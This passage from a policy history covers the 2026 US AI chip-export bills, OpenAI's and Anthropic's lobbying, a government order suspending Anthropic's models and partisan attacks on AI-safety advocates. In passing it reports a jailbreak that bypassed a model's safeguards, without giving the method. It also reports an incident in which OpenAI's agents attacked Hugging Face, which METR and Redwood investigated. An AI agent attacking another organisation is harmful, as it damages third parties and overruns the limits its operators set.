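Anthropic publicly supported all three 2026 bills. It also left a major technology trade group that September because the group was trying to soften them. Chris McGuire, the former official, called the MATCH Act critical to American and allied dominance in advanced chipmaking. The legislators gave similar reasons. Representative Maggie Goodlander, a Democratic sponsor, said, "America, not China, should lead the world in AI."

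Khan returned to the debate at the Institute for Progress, the think tank that had compared American and Chinese computing power. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, proposes extending America's lead to gain time to manage the risks of AI that automates AI research, and to give the United States more influence in negotiations. Khan had asked for controls and separately mentioned cooperation in his 2021 Senate testimony, and the newer paper connects the two. He and his co-authors are not sure that the benefits of deliberately slowing AI outweigh the drawbacks.

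In July 2026 it was unclear how the bills could become law. The House passed its defence bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*, but that bill had no comparable chip provisions. A week earlier, Senate Democrats had blocked debate on the Senate's version for reasons unrelated to chips.

In November the Democrats won Congress, and Huang admitted to an affair with a woman whom American intelligence reportedly identified as a Chinese spy. Beijing rejected the allegation. The woman had worked for Megaspeed, a Singapore company that the United States was investigating for smuggling Nvidia's chips. Within days, sponsors of all three bills called for adding them to the defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Mint's *Jensen Huang controversy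 triggers fresh US push* reports that Jeffries and the outgoing Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, supported several of the restrictions.

The White House did not endorse the bills, but it became involved with them. Mast said it had added the provisions on foreign data centres to AI OVERWATCH, and officials gave technical advice on the MATCH Act. Citing people familiar with private negotiations, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott became the last of the congressional leaders to agree to include the three bills. Congress had not yet released the final text or voted on it.

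Negotiators had made some concessions. An earlier draft had forbidden ASML and other foreign toolmakers to service restricted machines in China, but they would now be able to do so with American permission. The chip ban starts with Blackwell, which Trump had repeatedly said China should not have, so it excludes the H200, which is a generation older. If the final text follows Eastland's description, the act would turn Trump's existing limit into law for 18 months but leave unresolved the H200 dispute that had started the fight.

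An election and a scandal did more than safety advocates to change the outcome in 2026. Anthropic and others had also wanted strict controls in 2025, when the GAIN AI Act failed. The advocates contributed by helping to prepare detailed proposals for legislators who suddenly wanted to act. CSET's papers had played roughly the same role for the Biden administration.

### OpenAI changes its position

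OpenAI supported the controls less steadily than Anthropic did. In March 2025 it told the administration that it favoured "strict export controls" on China. By June 2026 its proposals for federal law had one line on strengthening export controls and did not mention China. In October, *OpenAI goes quiet on China chip controls, in a win for Nvidia* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Politico report in which congressional aides and lobbyists said the company had stopped pushing for limits, and one aide said its silence was helping Nvidia.

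OpenAI had reasons to avoid a fight with Nvidia. It needed Nvidia's chips and had received a $30 billion investment from the company that February. In August Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion for the first phase of an Ohio data centre that OpenAI would lease. A lobbyist gave Politico a different explanation, that companies did not want to challenge the president.

On 12 November, nine days after the elections, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had privately told legislators it supported tighter controls on chips and equipment. OpenAI also argued publicly, in a policy paper on data centres, that an American advantage in chips makes it easier for American developers to pace frontier AI responsibly and gives the United States and its allies more time for safety standards, oversight and international coordination (Kasanmascheff, *OpenAI Reportedly Backs Tighter AI Chip Controls on China*).

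Amodei made nearly the same argument that month, and both versions have the same weakness. In its paper, OpenAI also called for more American data centres, to keep up with Chinese investment and benefit local communities. A company could use the chip lead to slow down, as OpenAI suggests, or fill the new data centres and go faster, and OpenAI does not commit to either in the paper.

The timing suggests that politics mattered at least as much as the argument. Nvidia's position in Washington had collapsed, and the party about to take over Congress wanted the bills. But OpenAI had reportedly been considering the bills for months, and told Politico in October that effective export controls were still part of its strategy. The two leading American developers now justified chip controls partly as a way to slow down, which no official had done in 2022.

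### Arguing from premises one rejects

Most people in Washington cared more about beating China than about pacing AI development, so safety researchers who wanted support for chip controls were tempted to argue that the controls would help America win.

Mowshowitz did this openly in his May 2025 post. He wrote that he disagreed with putting the race ahead of humanity's survival, though he understood why people did. He then argued on their terms that if they wanted to win the race, they should "try and actually win it", and that selling the chips that gave America its advantage was a strange way to do that.

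Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, objected in the comments on LessWrong. He thought AI safety people often mistakenly push others towards a bad outcome because the others' bad reasoning offends them. He asked why anyone who wanted international cooperation would help the government race more effectively. He retold an old joke about three men facing the guillotine. The blade jams for the first two, and the executioners take this as a sign from God and let them go. The third man, an engineer, looks up and explains how to fix the blade.

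A commenter called orthonormal defended Mowshowitz. According to the commenter, Mowshowitz rejects the belief that America should build superintelligence before China. He thinks nobody should build it soon, and that this is also a reason to support chip controls. Many of his readers do want America to build it first, but oppose chip controls. The commenter argued that Mowshowitz can show these readers that their belief implies support for the controls, without pretending to share it.

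The post seems honest because Mowshowitz told his readers which premise he rejected, and he believes both the conclusion and the reasoning he gave for it. The practice becomes misleading when an adviser leaves out a disagreement that the listener would have wanted to know about. A senator who votes for the MATCH Act to help America win might feel deceived to learn that the adviser who recommended it hoped American companies would use the lead to slow down. Khan's co-authored proposals and OpenAI's paper avoid this problem because both say publicly what the lead is for.

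Ngo's worry still applies when safety advocates are honest, though. Trump gave their premise in its simplest form in his reply to Amodei, that "whoever wins AI wins". An official who supports the chip controls for that reason can also use it to justify refusing safety tests, subsidising faster development, or rejecting any agreement with China. Each time safety advocates use the premise to defend the controls, they make it a little more respectable as an argument for these other policies.

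One blog post or testimony may add little to talk of a race, since Sacks, Mast and Huang all spoke of one without encouragement from safety researchers. Parts of Mowshowitz's post also make the race look less alarming. He disputed Schmidt's suggestion that Chinese technology was overtaking America's, noting that the Chinese retailer Temu sold less than a tenth as much as Amazon and that TikTok was only the fourth-largest social media app. Corrections like these resemble Jeffrey Ding's work in 2018 and give officials less reason to hurry.

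Arguing for chip controls only as a way to win the race with China also had a practical weakness. Sacks could reply that selling chips wins the race, and the dispute was then about market share and Huawei's factories. If he had been right, advocates who made only that argument would have lost, even though their real reason for wanting the controls had nothing to do with winning.

Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, questioned whether people who fear AI should want the controls. He argued that America's mistakes were useful if they delayed dangerous AI, even when they helped China, because he thought China had little interest in racing to AGI. He said he would rather have three more years than bet on American companies being more careful. But he conceded that keeping chips in Western hands would make it easier to ban AGI research later, if the government ever decided to, which is an argument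 for chip controls that doesn't depend on a race.

### June 2026: export law applied to Anthropic's models

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with extra safeguards for public use. On 12 June the US government sent the company a letter ordering it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Because the company could not reliably tell which users were foreign nationals, it turned both models off for everyone.

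BIS had used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a company that a particular export now needs a licence. Flynn had warned in 2020 about a rule that treats sharing technology with foreign colleagues as an export, and the letter also applied that rule to the staff of a leading AI company. In ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, McGuire explained that the Biden administration had exempted most of its controls on new technologies from the rule because it would have harmed American business.

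The reasons for the letter are still disputed. The government acted after a partner reported a jailbreak, a way to bypass Fable's safeguards and get Mythos's abilities. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) names the partner as Amazon. Anthropic replied that the methods were simple and that other companies' public models had similar weaknesses. A security researcher who saw the work called it defensive research. According to a single-source report, officials also feared that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, but Anthropic said nobody had raised this with the company.

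Anthropic had clashed with the government earlier that year after refusing to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, so officials may have treated it more harshly than they would have treated another company. But they also asked OpenAI that month to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners, which suggests they feared the new models more generally.

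The Commerce Department first let about 100 organisations use Mythos again and then lifted the controls on 30 June. According to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks in the models. The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls* adds that the company promised to work with officials on security for future releases and to report malicious use, and that the department reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement.

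Some safety researchers had wanted governments to have a power like this. The first item on Muehlhauser's 2023 list, written while he was on Anthropic's board, was export controls on the most capable models. *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (EIN Presswire, 2026) quotes a statement in which Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe AI, but through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The June directive came by private letter, under a law Congress had written mainly for other technologies.

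*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer 2026) distinguishes two standards the government could have used. It could restrict a model only if the model adds to what an adversary can already do, or restrict any model with a dangerous ability, even if other available models have it too. Anthropic relied on the first standard when it said other models had the same weaknesses. Helen Toner had judged chip controls in a similar way, by asking what the buyer would do instead. People who fear catastrophe often prefer the second standard, because nobody can take back an ability once it has spread, and proof of danger may come too late. Without a published standard, Anthropic could not know which one its next model would have to meet.

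James Lewis, writing for the think tank CEPA, considered the episode a false alarm. He thought officials had exaggerated the danger, that other countries had comparable hacking abilities, and that foreign customers would now turn to Chinese models that nobody in Washington could switch off. His evidence for the prediction about customers is thin, since the ban lasted only 18 days. Huang makes the same complaint about chips, but Lewis was writing about the products of a company that had argued for strict controls.

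McGuire, who supports strict controls, was troubled that Canadians could not use the American models while loopholes still let China buy the chips to make such models. Safety researchers had argued for years that officials should control chips and equipment first and leave most software alone. In June 2026 the government did nearly the reverse, and it did not need any advocate's agreement. As reported, the three bills in the defence package would make it harder for officials to permit chip sales to China, but officials could still stop an American model with a private letter.

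## 2025–2026: charges of partisanship and how safety groups answered

David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, disagreed with safety advocates about more than chip sales. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it frightened people about AI to get rules that would hurt smaller competitors. A month later he blamed effective altruist donors for Americans' distrust of AI. Other critics said safety advocates were helping China, although in 2023 Jacobin had accused longtermists of pushing a new cold war against it.

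### Did effective altruist money make Americans afraid of AI?

Sacks's first charge followed Anthropic's support for SB 53, a California law that requires AI developers to be more open about safety and protects whistleblowers. According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, no other major AI company publicly backed the bill. Jack Clark of Anthropic replied that the company would have preferred a federal law but Congress was slow, and that simple rules could spare start-ups. SB 53 mostly spares them. Amuse on X's *Beijing's Trojan Horse* (2026), a newsletter essay that attacks such laws, concedes that the law's duties on catastrophic risk apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Anthropic may still gain from rules that cost its large rivals more, but this law does little to protect it from start-ups.

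*You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) describes the second charge. Sacks wrote that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" funded by Moskovitz, Bankman-Fried and other donors had caused the public's distrust of AI. He relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies the organisations that warn of AI catastrophe. She had listed hundreds of them and counted more than $1 billion in funding from a small group of donors, with Open Philanthropy by far the largest. As evidence that the money had increased distrust, Sacks cited a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% of Americans.

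The $1 billion covers the study of catastrophic risks, including work in university laboratories, as well as publicity. Open Philanthropy replied that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on AI's risks and believed technology had greatly improved human life. This answers the suggestion that the organisation opposes technology, but not whether its grants changed public opinion.

China and the United States differ in too many ways for one poll to show the effect of American donations. Changes within the United States are a better test. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) found that the share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, after ChatGPT came out. It has since stayed between 50% and 52%, while safety groups kept spending. Republicans were also the more worried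 party until 2024, which one would not expect if propaganda by Democratic donors were causing the concern.

Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worried about cheating, bias and jobs rather than extinction. He was only partly right. Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues (2025), in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, reported that 56% of Americans thought AI would threaten the future of humanity. Safety groups may well have helped to spread that fear, but Hollywood films did too. In the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), a Minnesota truck driver cites *The Terminator* to explain the public's worry about losing control of AI.

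### The charge of serving Beijing

James Erwin of Americans for Tax Reform, a conservative lobbying group, made this accusation most plainly in *‘Effective Altruists’ Want China To Win The AI Race*. He argued that regulation would slow American companies while Chinese ones surged ahead, and pointed out that Moskovitz had been one of Biden's largest donors. Erwin's article gives a reason to think the rules would help China, but no evidence that anyone proposed them for that purpose. President Trump went further, predicting in a post quoted in Mother Jones' *The Trump administration’s hard-on for AI, explained* (2026) that AI's critics would turn out to be working for people who did not have America's best interests in mind.

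Critics most often cited an event that Senator Bernie Sanders held at the Capitol on 29 April 2026, where four scientists discussed the danger of AI for about 75 minutes. Max Tegmark and David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, spoke alongside two Chinese experts, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, who took part online. Xue, a professor at Tsinghua University, chairs China's national expert committee on governing AI. Zeng, one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors in 2020, leads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance.

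Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) reports that all four thought warnings of human extinction were not exaggerated. Zeng said today's systems already posed catastrophic risks because people overestimate what AI understands. Xue said international efforts to govern AI were fragmented because of uncertainty about the risks and tension between the US and China.

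Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Fox News that he respected Sanders's concerns but that Americans should not discuss them in partnership with the Chinese Communist Party (*Bernie Sanders' plans to schmooze with top Beijing AI experts ignites backlash*, 2026). Representative Pat Harrigan noted that Beijing had just blocked Meta's purchase of the AI start-up Manus, and objected to giving China "a seat at the table" on American policy.

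Listeners had good reason to bear the guests' official ties in mind. Xue, a counsellor to China's State Council, told the audience that the AI race was "an inaccurate narrative", a view that suits his government. But Ó hÉigeartaigh and other Western researchers, who held no such position, had reached similar conclusions. In Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026), Sanders said that if Trump could sit down with Xi, American scientists could sit down with Chinese ones. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was among those who criticised the invitations, and five months later he led the American side in official AI talks with China.

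Sanders is more open to criticism over a bill he introduced in March with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. It would stop construction of new AI data centres in the United States until Congress passed broader rules, but it would not bind China. Anyone who thinks an American lead over China in AI matters can reasonably object to that.

*Beijing's Trojan Horse* tries to support the charge without relying on Chinese payments. It defines an influence operation as a set of American institutions whose work reliably helps China, even if the people in them do not know it. The essay admits that the Future of Life Institute, its main example from AI safety, is not Chinese-funded in any direct sense, and that the institute's largest donor is Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The Chinese-linked grants it describes went to environmental groups and universities for work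 on clean energy. The definition is so loose that Nvidia would also be part of an influence operation whenever it lobbied to sell chips to China.

A report from the Bitcoin Policy Institute (2026) has more evidence, but most of it concerns other people. The institute found that Chinese state media and a network of non-profits with money from the Shanghai-based businessman Neville Roy Singham had campaigned against American data centres. It also counted more than $2 billion from the charities of a Swiss and a British billionaire. Three Republican committee chairmen then asked the FBI and the president's science advisers for information about foreign campaigns, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Chairmen Guthrie, Joyce, and Latta Request Investigation of Foreign Adversaries’ Efforts*.

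The same report says the state media and Singham's network attacked American export controls. Anthropic, Khan and many other safety advocates spent 2026 trying to make those controls stricter, which Beijing would have told them to stop doing if it were directing them.

### The Stanford Review and the resignation of Jacob Coxon

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic because it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". His post got more than 100 million views. Sacks suspected that professionals had arranged its success. Amuse on X's *Follow the Power* gives his reasons. The Wall Street Journal had published its interview with Coxon about 18 minutes before he posted, and the first three people to share the post with comments all worked for advocacy groups. One of those groups, Encode AI, was due to receive $516,000 from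 a fund associated with Jaan Tallinn in 2025, and another, the AI Futures Project, was due more than $2 million.

The newspaper must have known in advance, as newspapers often do with exclusive interviews. Advocates who know one another also tend to share the same news quickly. *Follow the Power* itself says that "no document shows Tallinn directing a post". Sacks had a better point about the substance. When a reporter asked Coxon whether Anthropic was cutting corners, he said, "No, not yet." Coxon had given a forecast and an opinion, which many people treated as a disclosure.

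In October The Stanford Review, a conservative student publication, placed Coxon's resignation in a longer chain of events. The chain began in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and two bills in Congress followed. Then 1,300 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the government to slow the automation of AI research. METR, a testing group, and Redwood Research, a safety organisation, published a 91-page investigation of the attack. Coxon resigned, and Amodei called for a slowdown. The Review concluded that effective altruists had used these events in a premeditated campaign.

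Much of its evidence consists of old jobs, donors, accounts on the Effective Altruism Forum, and who had once dated or shared a house with whom. Some of the details hold up better than others:

- The Review says Anthropic is the main funder of Public First, a group that supports candidates who favour AI regulation. That is about right, since Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) puts Anthropic's share of the group's $80 million at half.
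- It says Tallinn leads the Future of Life Institute, but Tegmark is its president.
- It connects Page Hedley, who helped with the employees' letter, to Bankman-Fried through a charity that had received $17.9 million from FTX's fund. Hedley joined the charity in 2024, more than a year after FTX collapsed.
- It treats METR's and Redwood's investigation as groundwork for the campaign, but does not dispute any of the findings.

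Some of this activity was certainly organised. Hedley's group and Encode AI openly supported the letter, and somebody arranged Coxon's interview. But the campaign depended on OpenAI's agents attacking another company, which no effective altruist is known to have planned. Shared donors show that the groups had similar views and knew one another. To show a common plan, the Review would have needed evidence like the email Bordelon obtained in 2023, in which a RAND scientist circulated a licensing proposal and asked for discretion.

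Evidence of that kind exists about a campaign on the other side. Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* describes how Build American AI, working through marketing agencies, offered influencers money to present Chinese AI as a threat. Some offers were $5,000 for one TikTok video. The offers became public because one went to Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who reports on paid influencers.

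### The opposite charges from the left

Jacobin had accused longtermists of warmongering, using reasoning much like Erwin's. Both started from real facts about donors and careers, then inferred people's motives from who would gain or lose. Jacobin took support for chip controls, which hurt China, as a sign of wanting a cold war, and Erwin took support for a slowdown, which would help China, as a sign of wanting China to win. Each accusation fits only some of the policies that safety advocates support. Amodei proposed both slowing down and withholding chips from China in the same essay, which makes little sense for either a warmonger or an agent of Beijing.

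The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* criticizes the movement from the left. It argues that effective altruism gives rich people a moral excuse for gathering money and power, although it grants that many in the movement fund worthwhile projects. This criticism is unrelated to China, and the Anthropic co-founders' fortunes make it harder to dismiss.

Working with conservatives did not protect opponents of the AI industry from charges of partisanship, because the socialist left also attacked these alliances. On 15 September 2026 Sanders and two trade union leaders appeared at a Washington conference with Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and an organiser of the rally that preceded the 2021 attack on the Capitol. In *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, Curi (2026) thought AI was scrambling political alliances. World Socialist Web Site's *The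 "Pro-Human Assembly" on AI* (2026) accused Sanders and the unions of allying with the "fascist right".

### Super PACs on both sides

Safety advocates also tried to win support in both parties by paying for election advertising. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if it does not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Opponents of strict AI regulation launched a network of super PACs, Leading the Future, in August 2025. Its main donors were the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It has one branch for Democrats, another for Republicans, and a non-profit arm, Build American AI.

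People who wanted more regulation responded with Public First. Anthropic gave it a first $20 million in February 2026, according to Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). Blaze Media's *The divisive issue that could decide the midterms* (2026) reports that Public First promised to help candidates of either party. The figures below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published a few days after the November elections.

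| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | Light federal rules that replace state laws | Stricter regulation |
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress it backed | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates who won | 41, with two races undecided | 10 |
| Alex Bores's primary in New York | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

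Leading the Future had a higher success rate than Public First (85% to 59%), but it backed many candidates in safe seats. It also lost most of its riskier bets, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. The largest of these was on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, whose defeat was one of the year's biggest surprises. Both networks had mostly stopped spending by then. HR News' *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) cites an Intercept analysis that found the two networks put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections.

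Bores had written New York's AI safety law, so his defeat in June was Leading the Future's clearest success. But it also led OpenAI's employees to protest, Brockman to withdraw a planned $25 million donation, and the network's only named Democratic donor to say he would not give again. Some of the winners it backed also disagree with it, including Byron Donalds, the new Republican governor of Florida, who came out in favour of state AI laws after the network spent over $2 million on him.

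The winning candidates Public First backed included Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, Democrats who had written AI laws in California and Colorado. The group had also supported Republicans such as Celeste Maloy of Utah, who introduced a bill on testing AI systems for nuclear risks. But UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* relays a TechCrunch report that several Republicans the group backed lost and that it did better with Democrats. These results are weak evidence of whether Republican voters objected to AI safety, because Democrats won nearly everywhere that year. They still leave Public First with more allies among Democrats than Republicans.

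### Keeping or dropping the name

In late September 2026 a memo circulated in the White House that called effective altruism alarmist, globalist and sectarian, according to an Axios report relayed by Yáñez-Richards (2026) in *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA*. The Defense Department had posted the slogan "Americanism, not Effective Altruism". Anyone seeking Republican support had an obvious reason to avoid the name "effective altruism".

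Amodei had already denied the effective altruist label, but it didn't help him much. The New York Post still linked him to the movement when it attacked the people calling for a slowdown. The connection was easy to make because he had once shared a house with Karnofsky, The Standard reports. A person who denies a label while keeping the friends, donors and ideas that go with it can look as if he is hiding something.

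The Centre for Effective Altruism explained itself instead. Zachary Robinson told Khaleej Times that "our ideas are just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes", and that the criticism had made people curious. Peter Singer also defended the movement by name in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, citing GiveWell's estimate that donations to the charities it recommends will save more than 340,000 lives. The estimate is a good reply to people who call the movement a cult, but it gives Republican senators no particular reason to worry about AI.

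The Economist partly defended the movement against the administration. In an editorial that appeared in Hindustan Times as *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, it called the officials' attacks too crude and praised effective altruists for foreseeing how fast AI would improve. It also said they had probably sped AI up by helping to start OpenAI and Anthropic, a criticism that many safety researchers would accept.

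### Is AI safety a partisan issue among voters?

Eichen and colleagues found that in April 2025 party made no significant difference to people's views on regulating AI, after controlling for ideology, age, education and other characteristics. Politicians did not seem to divide by party either. That summer the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from Trump's tax bill, and 17 Republican governors had opposed the ban.

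Newer evidence comes from Pew, the Associated Press poll that included the truck driver, and three other surveys: Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026), the Program for Public Consultation's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgians want government to regulate AI; most oppose data centers* (2026).

| Poll | View | Democrats | Republicans |
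|---|---|---|---|
| Eichen and colleagues, April 2025 | Government should strictly regulate AI | 66% | 54% |
| Fox News, May 2026 | Protecting the public matters more than promoting innovation | 83% | 77% |
| Pew, June 2026 | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 56% | 49% |
| Program for Public Consultation, July 2026 | Create a federal agency for AI | 85% | 79% |
| Associated Press, October 2026 | AI is developing too fast | About 75% | About 50% |
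| Atlanta Journal-Constitution, October 2026, Georgia only | Government should do more to regulate AI | 82% | 61% |

The two October polls have the widest gaps between the parties, but their questions differed from those in earlier polls, so they do not prove that the parties moved apart over the summer. Pew's figures are better for tracking change because Pew repeats the same question. Since 2023, concern has risen by 10 points among Democrats and fallen by 10 among Republicans. Liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans account for most of the change, while moderates in both parties have hardly moved. Most of the Republican decline had happened by 2025, so the administration's attacks on effective altruism in 2026 cannot have caused most of it.

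Even so, voters divide less sharply by party on AI than on guns or immigration. At least about half of Republicans took the cautious side in each of these polls. About eight in ten Americans, including most people in both parties, told the Associated Press that it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control.

Democrats and Republicans disagree more about how to deal with other countries on AI. Six in ten Democrats told Fox News that the United States should coordinate with other countries on AI regulation, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently. Republicans were also more likely to tell the Associated Press that competing with China was highly important. Yet the Program for Public Consultation found large majorities in both parties for treaties to regulate large-scale AI. The questions' wording probably explains much of the difference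 between these results, because Fox News offered acting alone as the alternative, while the Program for Public Consultation asked about particular treaties. Republican voters may accept an agreement with China if a politician they trust proposes one.

It is also unclear how much voters care about AI. In an exit poll, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but the question combined fear of AI with anger about electricity bills and local construction. When the Democratic pollster David Shor asked voters in September to rank 39 issues by importance, AI came 22nd, even though it had risen quickly.

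Officials are further apart than voters. Trump has dismissed the warnings, and Democrats made the AI industry a target in their campaigns. Senator Ed Markey promised technology executives so many subpoenas that they would "need to plant new forests" (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*). Leaders of both parties supported some of the chip bills that autumn, but those bills were about China. If politicians keep telling voters that worrying about AI belongs to one party, many voters will probably come to agree.

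### Too much money in too few hands

Employees of the leading AI companies will soon have a great deal of money to give away, and many of them care about safety. Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, warned in *The Flood* that their donations could do harm. Only a handful of safety groups in Washington could use so much money, and most of them followed the same strategy. If the money entered politics through a few visible organisations, it could provoke opponents, raise suspicion and scare candidates away from the subject.

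His example was the Great American AI Act, a draft bill by the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte. It would have turned the strongest state rules on frontier AI into federal law and given more money to the government's AI testing centre. In return, it would have overridden many state laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a safety group with ties to Public First, ran advertisements against Trahan that linked the bill to school shootings and barely mentioned its safety rules.

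Leicht thought the group had two reasons. It expected a better bill if it waited, and it needed the child safety groups, unions and populists who had helped to defeat the ban on state laws and would never accept this bargain. He admitted that he liked the draft and that it would probably have failed anyway, but he feared that other politicians would learn not to propose compromises. The episode also fits badly with the Stanford Review's description of a single campaign. According to the Review, Anthropic was Obernolte's largest contributor, while a group close to an organisation that Anthropic largely funded was attacking his partner on the bill.

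Leading the Future's experience in New York supports Leicht's warning. Its spending defeated Bores, but it also angered OpenAI's staff and gave safety advocates a cause to raise money for. Spending by safety groups could just as easily provoke the same reaction.

Leicht wanted donors to fund more groups, and different ones, so that a conservative who worried about AI could find allies who shared the rest of his politics. That would require funders willing to support people they often disagree with. Muehlhauser had admitted in 2024 that Good Ventures was not the right funder for some conservative advocacy, and new donors from the AI companies might have the same reservations.

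Other safety advocates would rather stay out of party politics and provide facts that either side can use, as METR did when it investigated the Hugging Face attack. Its findings were useful to legislators, whatever their views on effective altruism, because they showed what the agents had done. But the Stanford Review still included METR's staff when it listed people's former employers and forum accounts.

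Coxon and the people who shared his post took the most public approach, as Yudkowsky had for years. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, persuaded Representative Greg Casar to take human extinction seriously. After Coxon resigned, about six members of Congress came to a meeting Soares had arranged with one, and they asked how much time was left and what they could do. Muehlhauser had expected public argument to have little effect until the evidence was clearer, but within weeks of the attack on Hugging Face, such argument was having more effect than he had predicted.

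But the new interest came mostly from Democrats. Casar, who leads the House progressives, wants the new majority to protect people from "AI billionaires". After the election, a spokesman for Leading the Future said that regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. He had an interest in discouraging his opponents, but he was right. Trump can also veto any bill until January 2029, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers. A safety law that only Democrats support would have to wait for another president.
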